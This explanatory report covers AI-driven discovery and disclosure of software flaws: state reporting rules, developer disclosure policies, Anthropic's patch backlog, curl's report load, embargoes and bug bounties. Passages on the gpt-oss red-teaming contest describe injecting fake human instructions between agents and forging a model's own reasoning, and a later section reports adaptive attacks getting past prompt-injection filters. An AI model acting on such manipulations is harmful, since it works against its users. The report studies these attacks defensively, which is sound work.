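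The limit on foreign sharing matters most when a maintainer does not reply. If Z.ai had found Tarn's flaw and Tarn's two volunteers lived abroad, Z.ai could have written to them. If they never answered, it could not have turned to CERT/CC, as the researcher could, because CERT/CC is a foreign organisation that does not supply Tarn. Z.ai might have been allowed to warn a foreign Linux distributor, but that depends on whether shipping Tarn makes the distributor a supplier.

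The encouragement to report to the state can also be hard to ignore. In November 2021, Alibaba's cloud business told the Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging library used worldwide. The company did not promptly tell the ministry, which responded by suspending it for six months from a partnership on sharing threat information.

Yicai reports that Z.ai and its partners were already submitting the flaws listed in the ledger to two national databases, CNNVD and CNVD. The organisation that runs CNNVD is part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. If CNNVD received most of the 2,436 flaws before fixes existed, the service could have had a checked list of ways into software used around the world. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the regulations had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days.

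The intelligence service can download GLM-5.3 and do the scanning itself, as can any other country's, but a checked list would still save it most of the work, which is sorting real flaws from thousands of candidates. A better reply is that national databases serve a defensive purpose, because the government needs to warn the operators of Chinese networks, and that other states also receive reports of unfixed flaws. This doesn't remove the risk, which depends largely on whether maintainers learn of a flaw before it reaches the databases. Neither Yicai's account nor the ledger's front page gives the order.

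The EU has a similar problem. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, has required manufacturers to report a flaw to the authorities when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it in their product. The duty applies to manufacturers anywhere in the world that sell products with digital elements in the EU. The table compares the Act with the Chinese regulations.

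| | China's 2021 regulations | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Suppliers of products in China | Manufacturers selling products in the EU |
| What sets off the duty | Learning of a flaw in their own product | Learning that attackers are exploiting one |
| Deadline | Two days | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within 14 days of a fix |
| Who receives the report | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
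| Duty on outside finders | None, but the regulations encourage reports and restrict sharing abroad | None |

The EU duty therefore covers almost nothing on the ledger. Finding a flaw with a model does not trigger it, and Z.ai would have to report only if attackers exploited a flaw in a product that Z.ai itself sells in the EU. Tarn's volunteers would not have to report, because the Act exempts people who develop free software outside a commercial activity. If criminals began using the flaw against customers of the phone app, the app's developer would have 24 hours to send its warning.

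Dozens of security specialists objected to a draft of the Act in a 2023 open letter, arguing that governments would collect unfixed flaws that spies and criminals would want to steal. The final text lets a national team delay passing a report to its counterparts in exceptional cases. The EU's collection should also be much smaller than China's, since attackers exploit only a small share of flaws and the European authorities cannot require reports of the rest.

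### Written policies

A developer can also set its own rules, called an outbound policy, for reporting flaws it finds in other people's software. AI companies often publish policies on receiving reports about their own products. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied these inbound policies at 264 companies.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is a detailed example of a reporting policy, although most of OpenAI's models are closed. It covers flaws in open-source and commercial software, whether a person or an AI agent finds them. A security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before it leaves the company, and a second engineer reviews findings made by a colleague. Reports normally include the flaw's impact, the affected versions and, where possible, a way to reproduce the problem.

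OpenAI generally follows the recipient's own reporting procedure. It prefers a security email address or GitHub's private reporting channel, avoids public bug trackers and generally does not take part in bug bounties. It also checks whether it uses the affected software itself, which is sensible but means it may protect its own systems before other users know about the flaw.

OpenAI's policy sets no fixed deadline for publication. The company usually publishes only with the consent of the supplier or maintainer. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if the recipient is unreachable or has not acted diligently, if the law requires it, or if OpenAI thinks publication is essential to protect itself or the public. It can also share a flaw without consent with CISA and similar bodies in the United States and abroad. Governments other than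 China's may therefore also learn of flaws before publication, though OpenAI's policy lets the company decide whether to tell them.

| | OpenAI's policy | Z.ai's ledger at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Check before reporting | Review by a security engineer | Screening and removal of duplicates; one account adds expert review |
| Contact | The recipient's own channel, in private | Notices to projects, according to Z.ai |
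| State bodies | Possible, at OpenAI's discretion | Submissions to CNNVD and CNVD |
| Deadline for publishing | None | None on the front page |
| Public count of secret flaws | None in the policy | Yes, with severity |

Volunteers may welcome the lack of a deadline, and Tarn's maintainers would rather test a fix without one. But a deadline also puts pressure on a supplier that would otherwise do nothing. "Has not acted diligently" is a vague standard for a maintainer to plan around. OpenAI can also change the policy at any time, and expects to do so as automated testing spreads.

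Meta, which publishes the Llama models, has had firmer terms since September 2020, when it was still called Facebook. It gives the recipient of a report 21 days to respond and 90 days to fix the flaw or show reasonable progress, after which it may publish the flaw. Meta wrote these terms before language models could find many flaws, but they don't depend on how Meta finds one. Nvidia and Alibaba have teams that receive reports of flaws in their own products. It is less clear whether they, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Mistral have committed to terms for reporting flaws they find in other organisations' software.

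Outbound reporting policies matter less for open-weight models because they bind only the company that writes them. Chen and the Tsinghua researchers chose to report what they found, but anyone can download GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which does not require users to report flaws. A closed developer can make reporting a condition of access and close the account of a customer who keeps flaws secret. Z.ai can set that condition for its partners, but not for everyone who has a copy of the weights.

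## Whether maintainers can fix flaws as fast as models find them

Reporting a flaw protects no one until someone acts on the report. In Tarn's case, the phone app's users received the fix 112 days after the researcher discovered the flaw.

Somebody has to reproduce each possible flaw that a model finds, judge its severity and check that nobody has reported it already. The maintainer then has to accept the report, write a fix, test it and release it, and users have to install it. Models have made possible flaws easy to find, but if the later steps still take about as much human work as before, finding more of them mostly adds to the backlog.

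### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed public figures on this queue come from Anthropic, a closed developer, which counts its findings at several steps. The front page of Z.ai's ledger only separates published flaws from secret ones. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its programme of early access for chosen defenders, and from the dashboard text copied to a security mailing list in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures are from the dashboard as Anthropic (2026) last updated it.

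| Step | 22 May, high or critical | 22 May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The model assigned the severities in the first three rows of the May column. When people checked 1,752 of those candidate flaws, they confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. Aspen Digital's review of the summer's events describes all 1,587 as high or critical, which overstates the number by almost half.

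Six outside security firms do most of the checking. They reproduce each flaw and reassess its severity, then somebody looks for an existing fix and writes the report. This is slow, and in May Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked for the raw findings instead, and 1,129 of the 1,596 reports went out unchecked. Others asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

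By 22 May, 45 days after Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April, 75 flaws had been patched, or about 1.7 a day. At that rate, the other 455 would take about nine months to patch. This is a rough illustration, not a forecast.

The sum treats every report as if it had arrived on 7 April, though a maintainer who heard of a flaw on 20 May had had only two days to fix it. It also misses patches that Anthropic didn't know about, since some projects fix flaws without announcing them. Both problems make maintainers look slower than they were. The sum also assumes that no new reports arrive, which has the opposite effect. Anthropic gives a much shorter figure of two weeks for the average time to patch a high or critical flaw, but this presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slow ones.

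Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched another 532 flaws, about 3.2 a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 more a day. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those may never need a patch, because 3,225 of the reports counted by November went out without an independent check and may include false positives.

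Outsiders have questioned these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote at the time that he found the low patch count odd, and he objected to Anthropic's withholding the details. Around the end of August, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard, which showed 421 patches, with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which marked 202 as fixed. The ledger marked another 245 as withdrawn, which Garrity took as a reason to doubt the share of findings that Anthropic counts as real. That inference is weak, because an entry can also count as withdrawn when somebody merely edits its details, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is stronger evidence. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated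 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

Organisations that fix their own code with paid staff do much better. In a single release of Firefox, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to companies repairing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers.

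A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43.

### The cost of checking

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of a search into five parts:

total cost = generating candidates + validating them + proving their impact + preparing fixes + triage

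Validating candidate flaws includes reproducing them and removing duplicates. Triage here means disclosing flaws and reviewing and shipping fixes. A cheaper model directly lowers only the cost of generating candidates. The cost of validating them is the number of candidates times the hours each one takes times the checker's hourly pay, so every false candidate adds to it.

Pesoli and colleagues' best example is a two-week search of Firefox with Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them, about one in five, as vulnerabilities. If each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking them all cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each accepted flaw. The hours and wages are assumptions, since Mozilla has not published its own figures. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs that found several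 dozen flaws, including an old one in the OpenBSD operating system. They put that at no more than $417 to $833 a finding, if "several dozen" means 24 to 48.

Their model shows when a cheap open-weight model would be the more expensive choice. Leaving out the costs of fixing, which are similar whichever model finds a flaw, each real flaw costs:

(generating one candidate + checking one candidate) ÷ share of candidates that are real

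The prices and shares below are invented, and the checker earns $150 an hour.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one candidate | $15 | $1 |
| Share of candidates that are real | 20% | 15% |
| Cost per real flaw, with an hour's checking | $825 | $1,007 |
| Cost per real flaw, with five minutes' checking | $138 | $90 |

If checking each candidate takes an hour, the open-weight model costs 22% more per real flaw, although its candidates are 15 times cheaper. The two models cost the same per real flaw when checking takes about 16 minutes. A defender with a harness that runs each candidate and discards those that do nothing might take less time than that, but a volunteer reading long reports by hand probably wouldn't.

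Cheaper candidates can also raise the total cost when the cheaper model is just as accurate. A budget of $1,500 buys 100 candidates at $15 each or 1,500 at $1 each. If each takes an hour to check, at $150 an hour, checking costs $15,000 for the smaller search and $225,000 for the larger one. The larger search should find more real flaws and may be worth the money, but the person who pays for it often doesn't do the checking. Pesoli and colleagues expect open-source maintainers to do much of that work unpaid. They still favour open-weight models for defenders because they think defenders cannot safely depend on a few closed developers.

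### What happened to curl

The file-transfer tool curl is a good test of whether maintainers can keep up because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the flaw reports throughout. The program runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and a small team maintains it.

In 2025 the problem was false reports. People asked a model for a vulnerability and forwarded the answer unchecked, hoping for money from curl's bug bounty. According to LWN, Stenberg first added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped answering it honestly. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and shaming them in public helped only a little. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to the code-hosting site GitHub. It returned to the reporting platform HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg,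 2026, *curl security moves again*).

Careful use of AI was already producing better reports. In October 2025 the maintainers finished checking 809 possible problems that two AI scanning companies had sent them. About 15% were real, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, so the maintainers fixed about 120 problems and had to rule out nearly 700 others.

From March the ordinary reports improved too. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, false AI reports were no longer a problem and 15% to 16% of all reports described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024. More of the others described genuine bugs that weren't security flaws. The bounty had ended only weeks earlier, and models were improving at the same time, so it's hard to say which change mattered more. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python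 and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

Better reports meant more work. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each one, somebody had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that this took up almost all his working days and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

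The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. One report arrived by email anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, no flaw needed an emergency CVE, and several other projects took similar breaks. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything, and he expected a backlog with more duplicates than usual once reporting reopened.

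Stenberg estimates that over 90% of submissions to curl in recent years rated below high severity. But on 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new OSS Scanner service, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle by two weeks. The fix still shipped only on 14 October, along with fixes for the 21 lesser flaws listed in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). An attack would have been very hard to carry out in practice, but the case shows why maintainers can't simply discard the reports they receive.

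In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a patch that would have created the flaw | 1 |

This may explain much of the gap between Anthropic's figures and maintainers' complaints. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, and 41 of curl's 45, or 91%, described a real problem, but curl's maintainers judged only 11% of the 45 to be vulnerabilities. The comparison is loose, because the firms may not have checked these 45, and curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg also found these problems more theoretical than the ones users report, and sometimes unlikely to matter in practice.

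### Duplicate discovery and embargoes

Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* warns reporters that a project may already have received their finding seven times. The security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it, according to VulnCheck, Garrity's employer. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's count of reported flaws also fell in November, after it discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings.

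The case for an embargo is weaker when someone else may find the same flaw, since that person may be a criminal who keeps it secret. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone else has a 10% chance of finding Tarn's flaw in any 30 days. Over a 90-day embargo, the chance is 27%. If easier searching raises the 30-day chance to 30%, the 90-day chance rises to 66%. Tarn's maintainers would have to cut the embargo to 30 days to bring it down to 30%, and they could do that only by writing and testing the fix in a third of the time.

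Maintainers argued about this in April and May 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list. Jeremy Stanley handles flaw reports for several large projects that allow embargoes of up to 90 days. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes projects so overloaded with private reports that accidental leaks were becoming more common, and developers pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Stanley considered publishing reports on arrival when others had probably found the same flaw, so that the whole community could help.

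His colleagues defended embargoes. They argued that some AI companies promise not to learn from business customers' data, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, longer than any embargo his projects allow. Searching is also slow and expensive, they said, so "anyone can find it" means anyone with enough time and money. Stanley settled for keeping fewer flaws secret and taking more care with public AI services.

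Tim Shephard, who had reported several serious flaws in the cloud software OpenStack, wanted shorter periods of exposure because many people can now find old mistakes that once took deep knowledge to spot. Klyver (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that anyone who uses a model to look for bugs must personally reproduce them before reporting them. A shorter embargo is compatible with a stricter duty on reporters, and a maintainer with fewer false reports to read could meet the shorter deadline more easily.

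On 26 October curl went further than Stanley had. Reporters must now file low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. He expects outsiders to help judge the reports and check the fixes, but he doesn't expect each report to take less work overall.

### What open-weight models add

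Closed models probably started most of the rise in reports. Reports to curl had doubled by April, before GLM-5.2 came out in June, and the thousands of reports in Anthropic's figures all come from Claude models. Curl's reporters rarely name the model, so we don't know how many of the later reports came from open-weight ones.

The developer of a closed model can slow its own reporting of flaws. When maintainers asked Anthropic for fewer reports, it could agree, and it could merge its own duplicates. Nobody can ask the same of everyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3. Ordinary customers of closed models don't coordinate with one another either, but the developer could limit how much scanning they do.

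Price matters more for embargoes. The argument that rediscovering a flaw takes time and money was already doubtful in April, and it is weaker after AISI's July tests, in which an open-weight model solved some tasks at a small fraction of a closed model's cost. Those tasks were short, and searching a large codebase costs far more, but the price gap may still be large.

Open weights also solve one of Stanley's problems, since a maintainer can run a model on a private machine to get help with an embargoed flaw. However, a volunteer project may not be able to afford a big enough machine.

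The unfixed flaws are the largest worry. On 2 November, 4,458 of the findings Anthropic had reported had no known patch, and the code they concern is public. By then, anyone could search that code with GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building working attacks in Anthropic's test. How many of the same flaws it would find is unknown, but researchers could measure this by running it on the old versions of the code as Anthropic publishes each finding.

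## Bug bounties and free security tools from open-weight developers

Curl's maintainers stopped paying for flaw reports after the money attracted too many false ones. Some AI developers pay for reports, but mostly for flaws in their own models and services, which doesn't directly help a project like Tarn. Tarn's volunteers would benefit more from a free scan of their code, or from free software that finds and fixes flaws.

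### What counts as a flaw in a model

A flaw in a model is harder to pin down than Tarn's unchecked number. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does what its refusal training should prevent. A prompt injection is text planted in something the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user. Neither comes from a faulty line of code that a developer could correct.

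Companies disagree about whether to pay for reports of flaws. Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 40% run a paid bounty, 16% accept reports without paying and 36% have no way to receive reports. Only 48 mention AI flaws in their policies. Nine of the ten that mention model extraction (copying a model by sending it queries, or stealing its weights) accept reports of it, compared with ten of the 14 for prompt injection and three of the 11 for jailbreaks. Google's policy excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI has argued that problems in a model "cannot be fixed directly".

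Publishing a model's weights changes which of these flaws are worth paying for. Theft of the weights stops being a concern, because anyone can download them. Jailbreaks matter less, because retraining a downloaded model achieves the same thing. Prompt injection matters as much as before, because the victim is the model's user, and an attacker can't retrain a copy running on somebody else's machine. Memorised personal data may be a worse problem, because anyone with the weights can search for it indefinitely without the developer noticing.

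### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a public contest to find problems in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. The contest ran for three weeks on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with a prize fund of $500,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). Anyone could enter, and each team could submit up to five previously unreported problems. OpenAI was looking for behaviour such as deception, sabotage, misuse of tools and data leaks, all of which would concern anyone who lets a model work on private code.

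*Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) sets out the rules. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere scored each problem from 0 to 10 on its severity, how many people it could harm, its novelty, how reliably others could reproduce it, and the method behind it. The ten best teams would receive $50,000 each. Entrants could inspect the weights but not retrain or alter them, which ruled out the simplest way of removing the model's safeguards. OpenAI had tested that method itself before the release.

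OpenAI's red-teaming challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 submissions, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). With ten prizes, roughly one submission in 60 won anything. A bounty would have paid for every valid report, but would have given people less reason to spend three weeks on one difficult problem.

One winning team, from the company Holistic AI (2025) and University College London, studied the model working as an agent, a program that uses tools and carries out several steps by itself. When the main agent handed a task to a second one, an attacker could insert an instruction that appeared to come from a person. This worked 67% of the time, though the same attack always failed on the model alone. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, produced the figure itself. If the figure holds up, testing a model by itself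 misses some of the flaws that matter when it runs as an agent.

*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* (Durner) highlights an entry by Charles Ye and a partner. They included text in a request that imitated gpt-oss's own reasoning about its rules, and the model acted on that text. Because they had the weights, they could examine the model's internal activity, and they found that it processed the fake reasoning much like its own. The attack also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The open-weight model therefore let outsiders study a weakness that OpenAI could then fix in its closed model.

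Durner, who received an honourable mention, found that his results varied a lot between the companies hosting the model and from one run to the next. After the contest, he corrected a chart in his entry in which a wrong baseline had reversed the direction of an effect.

Teams kept their findings private until the deadline and described their methods in public write-ups. Fifteen of them presented their work at a workshop in October. OpenAI said that every new issue could become a "reusable test". In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but asked who would act on the findings, and whether they would lead to changes or only to documents. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of changes it made as a result.

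### What a bounty can do after release

OpenAI can't recall gpt-oss-20b, but it can train the next version to resist a reported attack. Companies that host the model can add a filter, and users can stop giving their agents the permissions that the attack abuses. Other developers can run the same attack on their own models if the finder or OpenAI publishes it in a reusable form.

Publication also helps attackers, and the patch gap never closes for anyone who keeps the old weights. The harm is small for a jailbreak, since a criminal with the weights has easier options, but larger for a prompt injection that works on agents already in use. In Tarn's case, the maintainers could warn the Linux distributor before publishing the fix. An open-weight developer can warn the large hosting companies in the same way, but it doesn't know who else is running a copy.

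Software built around a model is easier to repair than the model itself. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on Llama, that could let an attacker run commands on the machine running it. Meta published a corrected version.

Meta also pays for reports of some flaws in the models themselves. It opened its generative AI features to bounty hunters in 2023 and gave more detail in 2024 on which reports it wanted. It accepts reports that demonstrate a privacy or security problem in its language models, such as a way to extract training data. If somebody extracted a stranger's address from Llama, Meta could pay the finder and remove the address from the next model's training data, but the address would remain in every copy already downloaded.

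Meta's bug bounty covers all its products, including Facebook and the Quest headsets, so its totals don't show how much people have earned for reporting flaws in Llama. In 2024 Meta received nearly 10,000 reports, of which nearly 600 were valid, and awarded $2.3 million, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). In 2025 it rewarded 800 of roughly 13,000 reports and paid out $4 million, or about $5,000 for each rewarded report, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Paid Out $4 Million via Bug Bounty Program in 2025* (2025). Around 6% of reports qualified in both years, less than half the share that curl's volunteers confirmed in April 2026, but Meta has paid staff to read the reports that don't qualify.

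| Programme | What qualifies | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss contest, August 2025 | New problems in gpt-oss-20b, without retraining it | $50,000 to each of ten teams |
| OpenAI's standing safety bounty | Harmful actions by its agents, leaks of its secrets; jailbreaks only in private campaigns | Paid |
| Meta's bounty | Privacy and security flaws in its language models, among other products | Paid |
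| 0DIN | Flaws in many developers' models | $500 to $15,000 |
| Mistral's disclosure programme | Flaws in Mistral's products | None mentioned |

0DIN is a bug bounty programme that Mozilla runs for flaws in other organisations' generative models. It covers Llama, IBM's Granite, Cohere's Command R and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research project, among others. 0DIN marks weight disclosure as not applicable for BLOOM because the weights are already public. An outside bounty like this gives people a reason to study a model whose developer doesn't pay for flaw reports, but only the developer can train a better version.

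The French developer Mistral AI takes flaw reports through a disclosure programme, and its contact page doesn't mention a reward. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba has long paid for reports of flaws in its online services, but it is unclear whether a weakness in the weights of Qwen, its open-weight model, would qualify. It is also unclear whether Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek pays for flaws in its models. Piao and colleagues class Huawei, which also publishes model weights, among the companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws.

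### Z.ai's Open Source Shield

Z.ai announced Open Source Shield on 14 August 2026, along with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, under the scheme, Z.ai audits open-source projects it selects, gives defenders access to its models, and adds code-auditing functions to ZCode, its programming product. According to Axios, maintainers can request an audit, in which a GLM model scans their public code for bugs.

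This would suit Tarn. The volunteers have no budget for security, and they could request the scan for a month when they had time to read the results. Their code is public, so sending it to Z.ai reveals nothing new. The list of flaws is sensitive, though, and a maintainer would want to know before signing up whether the Chinese national databases also receive it.

The scheme has no clear results yet. The flaws on Z.ai's ledger were already listed when the scheme began, so they can't be credited to it, and Z.ai does not seem to have published separate figures for the projects it has audited since. Useful figures would include how many findings the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, how many they fixed, and how long they spent on the rest.

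Developers of closed models make similar offers. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents Anthropic's programme as a way to give maintainers advanced AI to secure their code. Even with such help, maintainers still have many findings to judge, as curl's experience with Anthropic's scanner showed.

Maintainers who ran GLM-5.3 themselves would keep the findings away from Z.ai, but they would have to do all the screening too.

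### Meta's tools from 2025

In April 2025 Meta released a set of free security tools, several of which protect applications built on a model rather than ordinary software. SecurityWeek lists three of them. The model Llama Guard 4 checks text and images for harmful content. Prompt Guard 2 looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections in incoming text. LlamaFirewall, which also works with other companies' models, coordinates such checks and can block insecure code and risky connections to other software. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort content according to a policy the user writes. OpenAI says they were "trained without any additional biological or cybersecurity data", so they are of little use for finding flaws in code.

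Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which planted instructions are meant to mislead an agent. Prompt Guard and a second model that monitored the agent's reasoning together cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75%. The share of tasks the agent completed fell modestly, from about 48% to 43%.

Those attacks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested twelve published defences against attacks that kept changing until one worked. More than 90% of the attacks got past Prompt Guard. Publishing a filter makes adapting easier, because an attacker can download it and practise in private. The filter still stops careless attacks with little effort, but an agent with access to embargoed flaw reports needs stronger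 protection, such as having no connection to the internet.

That month Meta also released a new edition of CyberSecEval, its collection of security tests for models. It included AutoPatchBench, in which a model has to write a patch for each of 136 real flaws in C and C++ programs. In Meta's own trial, models wrote a patch that built and stopped the original crash in roughly 60% of cases. Meta then tried many other inputs on the patched programs and compared their behaviour with that of programs patched by people, and only 5% to 11% of the patches passed. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between them still shows the risk of accepting a machine-written patch because the crash has gone away.

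The Llama Defenders Program, announced at the same time, offered selected partners tools such as a detector for AI-generated voices, which companies could use against telephone fraud. Meta said it was working with companies including Zendesk, Bell Canada and AT&T. No one seems to have published what the partners gained. The tests have been of more lasting use to security work, because other developers can still run them on newer models.

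### The systems from DARPA's contest

A much larger set of free tools came from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran for two years and ended in August 2025. Seven finalists each built a harness that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. DARPA planted flaws in the programs so it could count how many each harness found.

Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. Entrants in the semifinal a year earlier had found 37%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and wrote patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 a task. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori took second and third place.

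All seven teams published their code, but the winning systems relied mainly on closed models. Team Atlanta also trained a small Llama model to fetch relevant code for its patching system. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had supported the contest with credits for their models. A maintainer who downloads one of these harnesses therefore needs an account with a closed developer or has to substitute an open-weight model. The contest never tested that substitution, so its effect on the score is hard to predict. Open-weight models have improved greatly since August 2025, and GLM-5.3 may well do better in these harnesses than the models the finalists used.

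The harnesses were also hard to install. In a 2026 paper on OSS-CRS, a framework for running these systems on an ordinary machine, members of Team Atlanta wrote that all seven remained largely unusable by outsiders because each depended on the contest's cloud set-up. They moved their own system to the new framework and ran it on eight open-source projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. That is a useful result, though small compared with the thousands of reports from Anthropic and Z.ai. However, the original systems were designed to produce a patch for each flaw they found, and overloaded maintainers lack patches.

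### Models trained for security work

Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco released in April 2025, is an open-weight model for security staff. Cisco took the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and trained it further on about five billion tokens of security text, such as descriptions of known flaws and reports on attackers. It is small enough to run on one graphics card. In Cisco's tests, it did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One test was to identify the kind of programming mistake behind a given CVE.

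These tests measure knowledge. They suggest the model could help an analyst sort alerts or summarise an advisory without sending anything to an outside company. They are weak evidence that it could find Tarn's flaw, because that would require reading unfamiliar code and noticing a missing check. Nobody appears to have measured whether teams that use the model respond to attacks faster.

Other researchers have trained a small model for that harder job. VulnLLM-R, which an academic team released in late 2025, has seven billion parameters and was trained to reason through code step by step. In a harness, it found more flaws in the team's test projects than CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, and it found previously unknown flaws in actively maintained projects. Like the DARPA teams, the researchers ran the tests themselves and were experts at using their own harness. A volunteer with an ordinary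 computer and little time might get much less out of it.

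## Giving defenders access before the weights are published

Anyone can download VulnLLM-R or the DARPA harnesses, so attackers can have them as soon as defenders do. A developer who wants defenders to have a new model first must give them access before publishing the weights, usually by releasing the model in stages.

### How a staged release works

A staged release often begins with hosted access. The model runs only on the developer's machines, so the developer can filter requests and close accounts as it could with a closed model.

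Developers can offer partner access at the same time, giving chosen security teams a version that refuses less, or functions that ordinary customers can't use. If a developer invited Tarn's two volunteers, they could scan their code with a model that most attackers could use only with filters, or not at all.

Publication ends both arrangements. A customer whose account the developer closed a week earlier can then download the same weights as the partners. The volunteers' head start helps only to the extent that they have fixed flaws and released the fixes by then.

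Until the weights are published, defenders must send their code to the developer to use the model, which is also the main drawback of closed models for them. Four days after GLM-5.3's launch, noze pointed out that people could use the model only through Z.ai's programming interface, which ruled it out for anyone whose code must stay on their own machines. This doesn't hurt open-source projects, whose code is already public, but a bank with private code might have to wait for the weights and so start using the model on the same day as the attackers.

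### GLM-5.3 from 14 to 28 August

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and promises the weights in two weeks | Z.ai's customers, with the most sensitive security functions reserved for selected partners and verified users |
| 18 August | noze finds no model newer than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's Hugging Face page | The same |
| Later in August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version | Anyone, for Flash |
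| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | Anyone |

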